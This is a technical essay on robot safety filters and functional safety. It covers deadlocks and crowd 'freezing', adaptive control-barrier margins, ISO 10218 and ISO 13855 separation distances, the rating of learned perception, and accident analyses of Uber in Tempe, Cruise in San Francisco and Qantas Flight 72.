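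With ε = 0.35 m, the filter lets the robot stand still at the entrance but not enter, which is a deadlock. If the bound grows to 0.35 m while the robot is inside, for example because its position has drifted, the filter becomes infeasible. With γ = 1 per second and ŷ = 0, the constraint for one wall requires the robot to move left at 0.05 m/s or more, and the constraint for the other requires it to move right at 0.05 m/s or more.

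The filter should close the corridor if the error could really be 0.3 m, since the robot might then touch a wall. The remedy is better information, such as measurements of the distance to both walls from a laser scanner. These can determine ŷ to within a few centimetres, even if the robot's position on the map is uncertain by much more.

### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a similar failure in robots moving through crowds. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

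The obvious explanation for freezing is that forecasts of people's positions become less certain further ahead. Suppose a crowd has one person per 2 m² of floor, each person has a radius of 0.25 m, and the robot has a radius of 0.3 m. The robot's centre must stay 0.55 m from each person's centre, which rules out 0.95 m² per person. If forecast error adds 0.2 m to that distance for each second ahead, the forbidden area per person reaches 2 m², the same as the floor area per person, after about 1.2 seconds. The forbidden discs overlap, so some gaps remain, but few of them connect to form a route.

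Other researchers had therefore tried to improve the forecasts of individual people or to cap their spread. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this can't solve the problem in general:

1. The planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, which counts the path's length and penalties for collisions.
2. Suppose it knows exactly where everyone will walk. The expected cost is then simply the cost of threading a path between fixed trajectories.
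3. The floor area stays the same as more people arrive, so their trajectories fill the free space and the lowest available cost rises.
4. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because it spreads the risk of collision over more of the floor.

In the example, even with perfect forecasts, each person would still block 0.95 m², which is nearly the whole floor at one person per square metre. Sparse crowds can also cause trouble. If three people walk abreast with gaps of 0.3 m, a robot 0.6 m wide has to go around them, although they would readily make room.

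The forecasts in this argument are perfect only if people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does, but people adjust to one another. If two of the three each moved 0.2 m aside, the gap would be 0.7 m and the robot could pass.

Trautman's remedy, called interacting Gaussian processes, forecasts the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate forecast for each and multiplies them by a factor for every pair at every moment,

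1 − α e^(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the range of the effect and α its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they coincide, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Joint movements in which anyone collides become very improbable, while a small sidestep costs little. The robot finds the most probable joint movement and follows its own part of it.

The method was tested in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs that included other planners and human operators. Trautman and Patel reproduce the results by crowd density in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. A planner that forecast each person's movement independently was unsafe in 63 per cent of runs (80 of 126), compared with 19 per cent (21 of 108) with the joint forecast.

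These totals overstate the benefit, because the joint planner had more of its runs in thin crowds. Weighting its unsafe rate at each density by the independent planner's mix of densities gives about 32 per cent overall, which is still half the baseline's rate. In the two densest groups, all five of the joint planner's runs were unsafe, so modelling cooperation let the robot cope with denser crowds, but only up to a limit.

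The cafeteria runs also show that excessive caution can be dangerous. In one run, a planner that did not account for people making room chose such an evasive route that the robot hit a wall.

### When people do not give way

A robot that counts on people to make room is unsafe when they don't. Trautman argues that forecasts in which everyone yields to the robot's chosen path would produce an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. He says that a joint forecast of the robot's and people's movements avoids this problem because it gives neither side priority. If a person keeps walking straight, the measurements outweigh the expectation that they will step aside, and the robot goes around.

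This works only if the robot gets the evidence in time. Under the sight-distance rule for blind corners, a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 2 m/s² must start braking 1.75 m from someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. If people usually step aside at 1.5 m, the robot has to brake before it can know whether this person will. At 0.8 m/s, it could wait to see whether the person steps aside before braking.

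A designer can therefore use the joint forecast to choose a path and keep a filter underneath that always leaves room to stop. The robot then needs people's cooperation to make progress, but not to stop in time. However, the filter also slows the robot. With the nearest person half a metre ahead, the same rule allows about 5 cm/s, so the robot is in effect frozen again.

People also respond to a robot's caution. Caltech's account of Trautman's work describes passers-by who ignored a robot that moved with purpose but gathered round one that paused, so that it could not start again. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains that pedestrians learn to assert priority over a vehicle that always yields, which can stall it. In the paper's game-theoretic model, the vehicle makes progress because pedestrians believe there is a very small risk that it will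 hit them, or a larger risk that it will enter their personal space. The model fitted well in a first trial with a real vehicle and human subjects under constrained safety conditions. The pedestrians seemed to be protecting their personal space as well as avoiding collisions, which suggests that a vehicle might make progress without threatening to hit anyone. A safety filter that keeps a wide distance from everyone removes both risks, which can leave the robot stalled.

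Stopping can also put the robot in the way. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of transit spaces, shows an airport robot stopping in people's path when it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept moving. The pedestrians could not tell whether to wait or go first. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), which concerns emergency evacuations, describes stopping when a crowd is detected as the industry default and warns that several stopped robots can obstruct a narrow corridor. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), which explores giving blind people more control over the robots that guide them, reports that freezing is still an open problem for these robots.

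### Margins that adapt to the place

The measurement-robust CBF sets its margin by the worst place in the building. van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis, proposes a filter called CALM-CBF that changes this in three ways:

- The error bound varies with position, so the margin is smaller where the robot can locate itself well.
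- The software divides the floor into cells and estimates the Lipschitz constants in each from sampled slopes. It uses only the cells that the robot could reach in the next two steps.
- A supervisor watches progress. When the robot stalls close to an obstacle, the supervisor ignores the steepest sampled slopes, which shrinks the margin, and lowers the speed limit. It reverses both changes when there is more room.

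The thesis compares three filters in two simulated settings, with three runs of each. Required clearance is how much wider than the robot's diagonal a gap must be for the filter to let the robot through.

| | Fixed margin | Local error bound only | CALM-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required clearance, narrow gap (m) | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Required clearance, clutter (m) | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Filter active, narrow gap (% of time) | 55.7 | 30.6 | 36.5 |
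| Filter active, clutter (% of time) | 83.3 | 83.1 | 77.4 |
| Reached the goal | No | No | Yes |

CALM-CBF cut the required clearance by 65 to 68 per cent with no collisions. Most of the reduction came from the local error bound, but only the full method got the robot through. When van Dolderen raised the maximum noise from 0.10 to 0.15 m, the robot deadlocked again.

The worst-case guarantee holds only while the supervisor uses all the sampled slopes, and even then the samples might miss the steepest one. In tight places the supervisor ignores some of the slopes, so the guarantee no longer applies. Driving more slowly doesn't make up for a smaller margin against position error. The robot on the rail overshoots by the full position error at any speed, although it hits more gently when it is moving slowly.

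The error bound is also probabilistic. It is three standard deviations, which the thesis equates with 99.7 per cent coverage. That figure applies to one axis, but for equal errors along two axes the coverage is 98.9 per cent. If the noise were independent at each of 50 checks a second, the error would exceed the bound about once every two seconds.

### Getting out of a deadlock

A filter can cause a deadlock even with perfect information. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a wide wall. The nominal command points straight at the wall, and the nearest permitted command is to stand still. Moving sideways is also permitted, but it is further from the nominal command, so the filter never chooses it.

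Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, treat such a deadlock as an unwanted equilibrium, where the pull of the goal and the push of the barrier cancel. Small random movements may free a robot, but it can get stuck again. Their controller computes a risk score from how close the other robots are and how fast the margins are shrinking. When the risk is low, the robot pursues its original goal. As the score rises, the robot gradually switches to a rotated version of that goal, and an additional barrier function keeps the pull and the push from lining up.

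Two robots that reach a doorway at the same moment can block each other because their situations are symmetrical. *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) detects this from the angle between the line joining the robots and their relative velocity, and adjusts the robots' speeds slightly so that one goes through first. In simulated doorways and intersections, it had no collisions or deadlocks, while the planners it was compared with failed. However, all the robots ran the same software, so the results may not apply to encounters with people.

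### Diagnosing a filter with no permitted command

When a quadratic program has no solution, the solver usually reports only that it is infeasible. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) derives a number, the feasibility reserve, that helps explain why.

Each constraint has a value b, the margin by which a zero command would satisfy it, which is negative if a zero command would violate it. For any set of constraint weights that add up to 1, the total is the weighted sum of the b values plus the most that the motors could add to that sum. The reserve is the lowest total over all such sets of weights. A permitted command exists exactly when the reserve is zero or more.

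In the closed corridor, both walls have b = −0.05 m/s. With equal weights, any sideways movement improves one constraint as much as it worsens the other, so the reserve is −0.05 m/s however strong the motors are. A smaller γ would bring the reserve closer to zero but never all the way, so only a smaller margin can open the corridor. A robot that needs to brake at 3 m/s² but can manage only 2 has a reserve of −1 m/s². Stronger brakes would solve its problem, and retuning might too, by changing how much braking the constraints require.

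When there are several robots, a third remedy is to adjust how each pair divides the responsibility for avoiding a collision. An equal split may require too much of a robot that is already braking to avoid another one, while its partner could do more. Sah and Keshavan compute the split that makes the smallest margin of any robot as large as possible. Any split preserves safety if the shares add up to the whole responsibility and every robot can meet its share.

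Sah and Keshavan simulated fleets of 6 to 12 robots crossing a 5.2 m square. Among robots with different motor strengths, the new division reduced the share of control steps in which some robot had no permitted command from about 50 to 6.2 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent with a central filter. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 of 160, so 15 per cent were still unsafe. The calculation needs the states of all the robots and does not cover later moments. Sah and Keshavan did not study deadlock or test on hardware.

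### Measuring caution, and the pressure to reduce it

Time to goal, timeouts and interventions each measure only part of a filter's conservatism. An average time to goal can leave out runs in which the robot never arrived, such as those in which the set-based filters timed out in front of an obstacle.

A low timeout rate can be a bad sign. In *TASC* (2026), a learned policy for service robots rarely timed out but collided in 17.4 per cent of runs with ten pedestrians. Training penalised timeouts as heavily as collisions, and the simulated pedestrians walked into the robot even when it had stopped, so waiting had little benefit. Among real people, stopping temporarily is usually safer than colliding.

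Counting interventions can also be a misleading way to measure excessive caution. In van Dolderen's narrow-gap scenario, the filter with only a local error bound was active less often than CALM-CBF, but the robot using it got stuck. A more direct method would be to replay each intervention in simulation without the filter and count how often the original command would have done no harm. However, an intervention that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been reasonable given what the robot knew at the time.

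Results also depend on how dense the crowd is. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or tests at unfamiliar densities, which makes methods hard to compare. In the cafeteria results, matching the densities raised the joint planner's unsafe rate from 19 to 32 per cent.

Operators have a clear incentive to loosen a filter that intervenes too often. They see every unnecessary stop, but rarely learn which stops prevented an accident. There appears to be little or no systematic field evidence of how often they loosen or disable robot safety filters. In one related case, the developers of an automated test car suppressed braking to avoid false alarms. Researchers openly make similar adjustments. For example, Vahs and colleagues raised the allowed risk so that their robot would move at all.

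In the corridor, an operator could restore traffic by changing ε from 0.3 to 0.1 m in a settings file. The robot would then pass through normally on days when its error stayed below 0.1 m, but the filter's log would look the same on a day when the error exceeded 0.1 m.

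## Safety-rated sensors and learned perception

Factories used safety-rated parts to protect people from machines long before robots used learned detectors or barrier functions. These parts are sensors and controls whose dangerous failures engineers have assessed against a functional-safety standard. If a factory robot works near people, its safety filter usually has to take its inputs from such parts or run alongside them.

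### What a rating certifies

A rating applies to a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone enters a given area. The rating limits the probability per hour that a fault prevents the function from working. ISO 13849 grades this probability in performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 grades it in safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Equivalent to one failure in | Matching integrity level |
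|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | – |
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | SIL 3 |

According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study by Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), engineers grade a device by first considering how often each of its channels fails dangerously. They then consider what share of faults its self-tests detect, whether it has a second channel, and how well the design resists faults that disable both channels at once.

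Suppose one channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If self-tests detect 99 per cent of these faults and stop the machine, undetected faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A second channel covers most of these, but not those that affect both channels, such as faults caused by an overheated cabinet. If a tenth of the undetected faults have a shared cause, the remaining rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

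The failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the failure rates of its parts. In a Siemens emergency-stop example that Ding and colleagues cite, detecting the button press contributes about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the safety controller contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹. The switches that cut the power also add to the total. If even one sensor has no established failure rate, the total can't be calculated and the whole function has no rating.

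### How light curtains and laser scanners work

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening. If anything blocks a beam, the machine stops. A dead lamp has the same effect on the receiver as a blocked beam, so it also stops the machine.

A safety laser scanner sweeps a laser through a horizontal plane and measures distance from the time the light takes to return. It compares the distances with zones an engineer has drawn around the robot. The scanner typically tests itself by measuring a reference surface inside its housing, checking its window for dirt, and briefly switching its outputs off to confirm that they can still switch off. Light curtains can reach PL e, and safety laser scanners usually reach PL d.

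Neither device can distinguish a person from a pallet. This helps make them easy to rate for safety, because "stop if anything thicker than a leg is in this zone" is a precise requirement that engineers can test with a set of cylinders, including a nearly black one. But the machine also stops for pallets, so many plants use muting. Extra sensors recognise a pallet by the order in which it blocks their beams, and the light curtain switches off while the pallet passes. A person who blocks the beams in the same order can also walk in without the light curtain stopping the machine.

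These sensors also leave some areas unmonitored. A scanner at shin height does not detect someone leaning over its plane. Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), an interview with a consultant at the sensor maker Leuze, describes a similar gap under light curtains. The old edition of ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices, allowed the lowest beam to sit 300 mm above the floor, which left room to reach underneath. The 2024 edition lowers this limit to 200 mm and requires designers to calculate how far someone could reach.

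### The separation distance

A robot doesn't have to stop whenever a person is nearby. In speed and separation monitoring, it may keep moving as long as the distance to the person is at least

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z.

The table explains each term with an example in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react, and then needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Distance (m) |
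|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts braking: 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | The robot's stopping distance | 0.20 |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it | 0.20 |
| Z | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.06 |
| S | Total | 1.36 |

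The first three terms are the sight-distance rule for blind corners. The last term plays the same role as the error bound ε in a measurement-robust filter. If a less accurate sensor adds 0.25 m of uncertainty, S rises to 1.61 m. The robot would then have to slow to 0.77 m/s at 1.36 m, where the better sensor still allows full speed, assuming it always brakes at the same rate.

Errors in the stopping time affect S more, because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. If a heavy load doubles both the stopping time and the stopping distance, S rises to 2.20 m. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes extra distance for scanner measurement error and worn brakes.

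No term covers a person whom the sensor misses, and S_h is too small for anyone who runs.

Some robot cells apply the principle with a simple rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) models cells in which a scanner monitors an inner protective zone and an outer warning zone. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone, changes its speed in proportion to the person's distance when they are only in the outer zone, and runs at full speed when both zones are empty. The researchers found this rule sufficient in their cells and easy for a safety assessor to understand.

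The example above shows why such a rule can be safe. At a crawl the formula requires 0.42 m, and at 1.0 m/s it requires 1.36 m. Halfway between these distances, at 0.89 m, the rule allows 0.5 m/s, for which the formula requires only 0.84 m. Because the required distance grows faster than the speed, the rule is conservative at every distance between its two end points.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, turn the separation requirement into a safety filter. They argue that ordinary monitoring stops robots unnecessarily because it assumes that people move at a constant speed. Their barrier function uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop. They compared two versions, and the one that mainly adjusts the robot's speed deviated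 63 per cent less from the planned path than the other. But the acceleration measurement becomes part of the safety function, so it would need its own failure rate before the function could be rated.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 addresses robot manufacturers, and Part 2 addresses the companies that build robots into working cells. In February 2025, new editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions.

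ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be collaborative, and even a gentle arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. The separation-distance formula is now in a normative annex, which makes it a requirement of the standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the new edition links separation monitoring to functional safety more explicitly than the specification did.

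According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the old edition required PL d for all safety-related control functions, while the new one sets a default for each function. For example, the default is PL d for a protective stop, which a sensor triggers, and PL c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers. Designers can depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

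ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) introduces Class I for weak robots and a test of the maximum force they can exert. IBF Solutions says that the controls of Class I robots usually need only PL b. Nelson Shea, who led the working group, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions instead of a few, and that every manufacturer has gaps to close.

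Since 7 September 2026, both parts have been harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive, so regulators presume that a machine built to them meets the legal requirements they cover. Both parts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. Assuming a walking speed of 1.6 m/s is easier to justify there than in a shopping centre with running children.

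### A failure rate is not an error rate

A scanner's failure rate and a learned detector's error rate measure different things. A random hardware fault, such as a broken transistor, occurs at an unpredictable time in a device that worked before. A network can fail to recognise a crouching person even when its hardware works correctly. It will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, and so will a second copy of the network on separate hardware.

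The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing or procedures can remove. Engineers usually prevent such failures with specifications, reviews and tests. These methods are harder to apply to learned functions because data define much of their behaviour, so there is often no complete specification to test against.

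Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour, and a learned detector misses the person throughout one approach in 10,000. That is an average of one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for PL d. To stay within the limit, the detector could miss at most one approach in ten million. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million independent approaches without a miss, or about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots would record that many approaches in about four months, but approaches by the same workers in the same buildings are not independent.

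This comparison is unfair to the detector in one respect, because a scanner's failure rate leaves out everything the scanner was never designed to detect. If one person in 1,000 approaches by leaning over the scan plane, a scanner in perfect condition misses all of these approaches. In this hypothetical case, it misses ten times as many approaches as the detector, but its PL d rating doesn't change.

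Engineers are supposed to find such gaps during the risk assessment and close them with a fence or another sensor. This works in a fixed cell, where they know in advance how people can approach. It is much harder for a mobile robot that meets overhanging loads, open drawers and people on ladders. A camera with a learned detector may see hazards that none of the robot's rated sensors can.

Rated sensors also limit a robot's performance, because it has to treat every object as a person who might walk towards it. Under the formula, a robot may come within 0.5 m of a pallet at only about 0.1 m/s. If it could reliably identify the object as a pallet, it could approach at close to full speed. But a detector used to allow this speed would be dangerous whenever it mistook a person for a pallet, so it would need the safety rating that learned perception lacks.

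In an October 2026 press release, the German testing company TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, which tests AI systems statistically and reports results with confidence limits. The companies want to use such results as evidence for certification. This could replace loose claims about accuracy with a bound, but the bound would be valid only for conditions like those in the test. TÜV SÜD says that the environments of mobile and humanoid robots are difficult to model and test in full.

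### Combining the two

The most defensible arrangement lets a learned detector make the robot more cautious but never less. The safety-rated sensor can stop the robot regardless of the detector's output. If the detector misses someone, the robot is as safe as it would be with the rated sensor alone, and a false alarm only delays the robot.

Suppose a camera with 0.25 m of uncertainty slows the robot when a person is 1.61 m away, and a scanner triggers a protective stop at 1.36 m. When the camera works, the robot slows smoothly and the scanner rarely has to stop it. If the camera fails, the scanner still stops the robot in time, as long as the person crosses its scanning plane.

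A safety filter can take the camera's place in this arrangement. It can use learned perception, a belief or a forecast to choose smooth commands, while a rated controller checks the robot's speed against the distance to the nearest object. The filter then doesn't need a rating, and its quadratic program doesn't have to run on the rated controller. The filter's margins should be wide enough that the rated stop seldom triggers, since a sudden stop can cause harm.

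The Bureau of Indian Standards text separates these uses by level. AI that makes automated decisions within a safety function has usage level A1. AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act, has level C. A camera that only slows the robot early fits level C, while one that makes the scanner ignore pallets fits A1 because its mistakes remove the rated protection.

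The same camera can move from one level to the other without any change to its software. If designers leave out a fence because the camera will see anyone who leans over the scan plane, a camera failure becomes critical for that hazard. Ding and colleagues avoid this kind of reliance in their test cell. Their robot's laser scanner stops it in front of obstacles, but they leave the scanner out of the safety case because nobody has established its failure rate or its independence from the robot's other software.

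Another option is to use two different detectors and stop the robot if either detects a person. Correlated errors limit the gain, as they do with repeated looks by a single detector. If each detector misses one approach in 1,000 and a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as similar training data, they both miss the same approach about once in 10,000. Factories have established methods for estimating how many faults two hardware channels share, but there is no accepted equivalent for two neural networks.

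A monitor that switches the robot to a fallback when perception looks unreliable adds another layer of protection, but a learned monitor has the same safety-rating problem as a learned detector.

### Standards for AI, 3D sensors and humanoid robots

In late 2026, functional-safety standards had no accepted route for most learned perception. The 2024 technical report notes that mature standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known set of adequate methods. Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements.

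Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. Part 1 will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. A safety filter around a learned policy would be of the second kind. The Serbian standards institute's page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, lists the part with worked examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. TÜV SÜD still described the series as under development in October.

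Three-dimensional sensors have advanced further because measuring distance doesn't require a network to recognise people. IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors, has had a part on stereo cameras since 2015, and SICK sells a 3D time-of-flight camera that it rates at PL c. Sonair's press release *Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional* (2026) announced a 3D ultrasonic sensor, certified up to PL d and SIL 2, that detects people above and below a laser scanner's plane. Such sensors can cover the space a laser scanner misses, but a robot that uses one still has to treat a pallet as a person.

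Stopping is itself a problem for humanoid robots, because a rated stop usually ends by cutting the power, and a robot balancing on two legs then falls over. Ding and colleagues built a cell in which a light curtain and a safety controller command a Unitree G1 humanoid to stop and stand still. Established methods exist for assessing every part of the chain up to the robot. But standing still depends on balancing software that runs on an unrated computer, so Ding and colleagues do not claim a rating for the complete function.

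Existing standards don't fill this gap, according to BSI's copy of the proposal for a new one, ISO 25785-1. The standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the new standard as a committee draft. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in developing it, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces closed or restricted to the public, so it excludes a humanoid that helps in someone's home.

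China is working on its own standards. In August 2026, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* reported a draft plan to write them by 2028. In December, 周 and 张 (2026) reported in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry would consult on mandatory national standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, was about whether to start these projects, so it didn't yet settle how a humanoid must detect a person or how it must stop.

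## Accidents in which automatic safety functions acted on wrong information

Several accident investigations describe automatic functions that worked as designed but acted on wrong information. A test car in Arizona withheld braking. A driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled over with a woman trapped beneath it. On three airliners, software pushed the nose down in response to a danger that didn't exist.

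Like these functions, a CBF filter applies a fixed rule to a computed state, so it can fail in the same ways. None of the functions was a CBF filter. The protection on the first of the three airliners comes closest, because it changes the pilot's commands only when the aircraft nears the edge of its permitted range.

An accident report can establish how wrong information led to a wrong action, often with timings accurate to a fraction of a second, but it usually can't show how common this is. Investigators study events that caused harm, while most wrong readings go unnoticed, and few reports give the number of hours in which the function worked properly.

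### Response withheld: Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 20 m/s (45 mph) and hit her at 17.4 m/s. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 m away, and tracked her until the car hit her. The table shows how the software interpreted those measurements, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

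| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
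| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class, which implied a likely goal, and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. It could not calculate speed from one position, so it treated the woman as stationary until it had a second, and then as a vehicle or bicycle following the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

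A worst-case reachable set would not have depended on how the system classified her. She reached the car's lane on foot, so a set that grew at walking speed from where the sensors first detected her would have included that lane by the time the car arrived. A filter using such a set would have slowed the car well before the impact, but it would also have slowed the car for people standing near the kerb.

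The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 m left. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because a false alarm could otherwise have caused an extreme and unnecessary manoeuvre.

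After that second, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, if the software had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact instead of suppressing braking, the car would still have hit the woman at about 14 or 15 m/s. Under the software's limits, the braking would have taken more than a second to reach full strength. Uber later let braking build up faster, by up to 20 m/s² each second. With that limit, the same estimate gives an impact speed of about 10 m/s.

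Wrong predictions had already kept the car from stopping comfortably. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 m away and needed about 42 m to stop, even under the old limits. But the software had just predicted that the supposed bicycle would stay in the next lane, so the car did not brake.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat as the fallback. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone's records showed that it was streaming a television programme. The software did not alert her when the suppression began. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors.

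The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, and because the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 4.5 m/s in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was evaluating its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the system's pedestrian function was specified only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at that moment.

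Uber later removed the suppression, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and let Volvo's system run alongside its own. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car needs more than three times as much distance to brake from 45 mph as from 25 mph, so its software has to react to objects much farther away, where measurements are less reliable. These tests therefore don't show whether the car needed the suppression on the road in Tempe.

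### Wrong response: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her, trapping her underneath. Its software classified this frontal collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the taxi drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

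In November 2023, Cruise recalled its 950 driverless cars to change their software. In its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise attributed the dragging to the misclassified collision. With the new software, a car stays where it is after a collision of this kind. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to analyse the crash, found that one of the taxi's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

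Each of the car's two fallbacks was safe only in some situations. If it stayed in its lane, it might be hit from behind, and if it pulled over, it might injure someone underneath it. Suppose the chance of a serious collision from behind was 1 in 1,000, and that the collision would do as much harm as the dragging. Pulling over would then be better only if the chance that someone was under the car was below 1 in 1,000. No software could reasonably be that confident that nobody was there a few seconds after hitting a pedestrian, and the woman's disappearance from the sensors' forward view was a reason to suspect that she was under the car.

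Under the rule, the choice of fallback depended on the type of collision, so one wrong label was enough to select the harmful fallback. A more cautious rule would have required evidence that the space under the car was clear.

### Response to nothing: Qantas Flight 72, 2008

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets an aircraft's wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight computers of the Airbus A330 therefore push the nose down when the angle gets too large, even if the pilot commands otherwise.

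On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011). Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured. At least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened, and the ATSB found that injuries were much more common and more severe among them.

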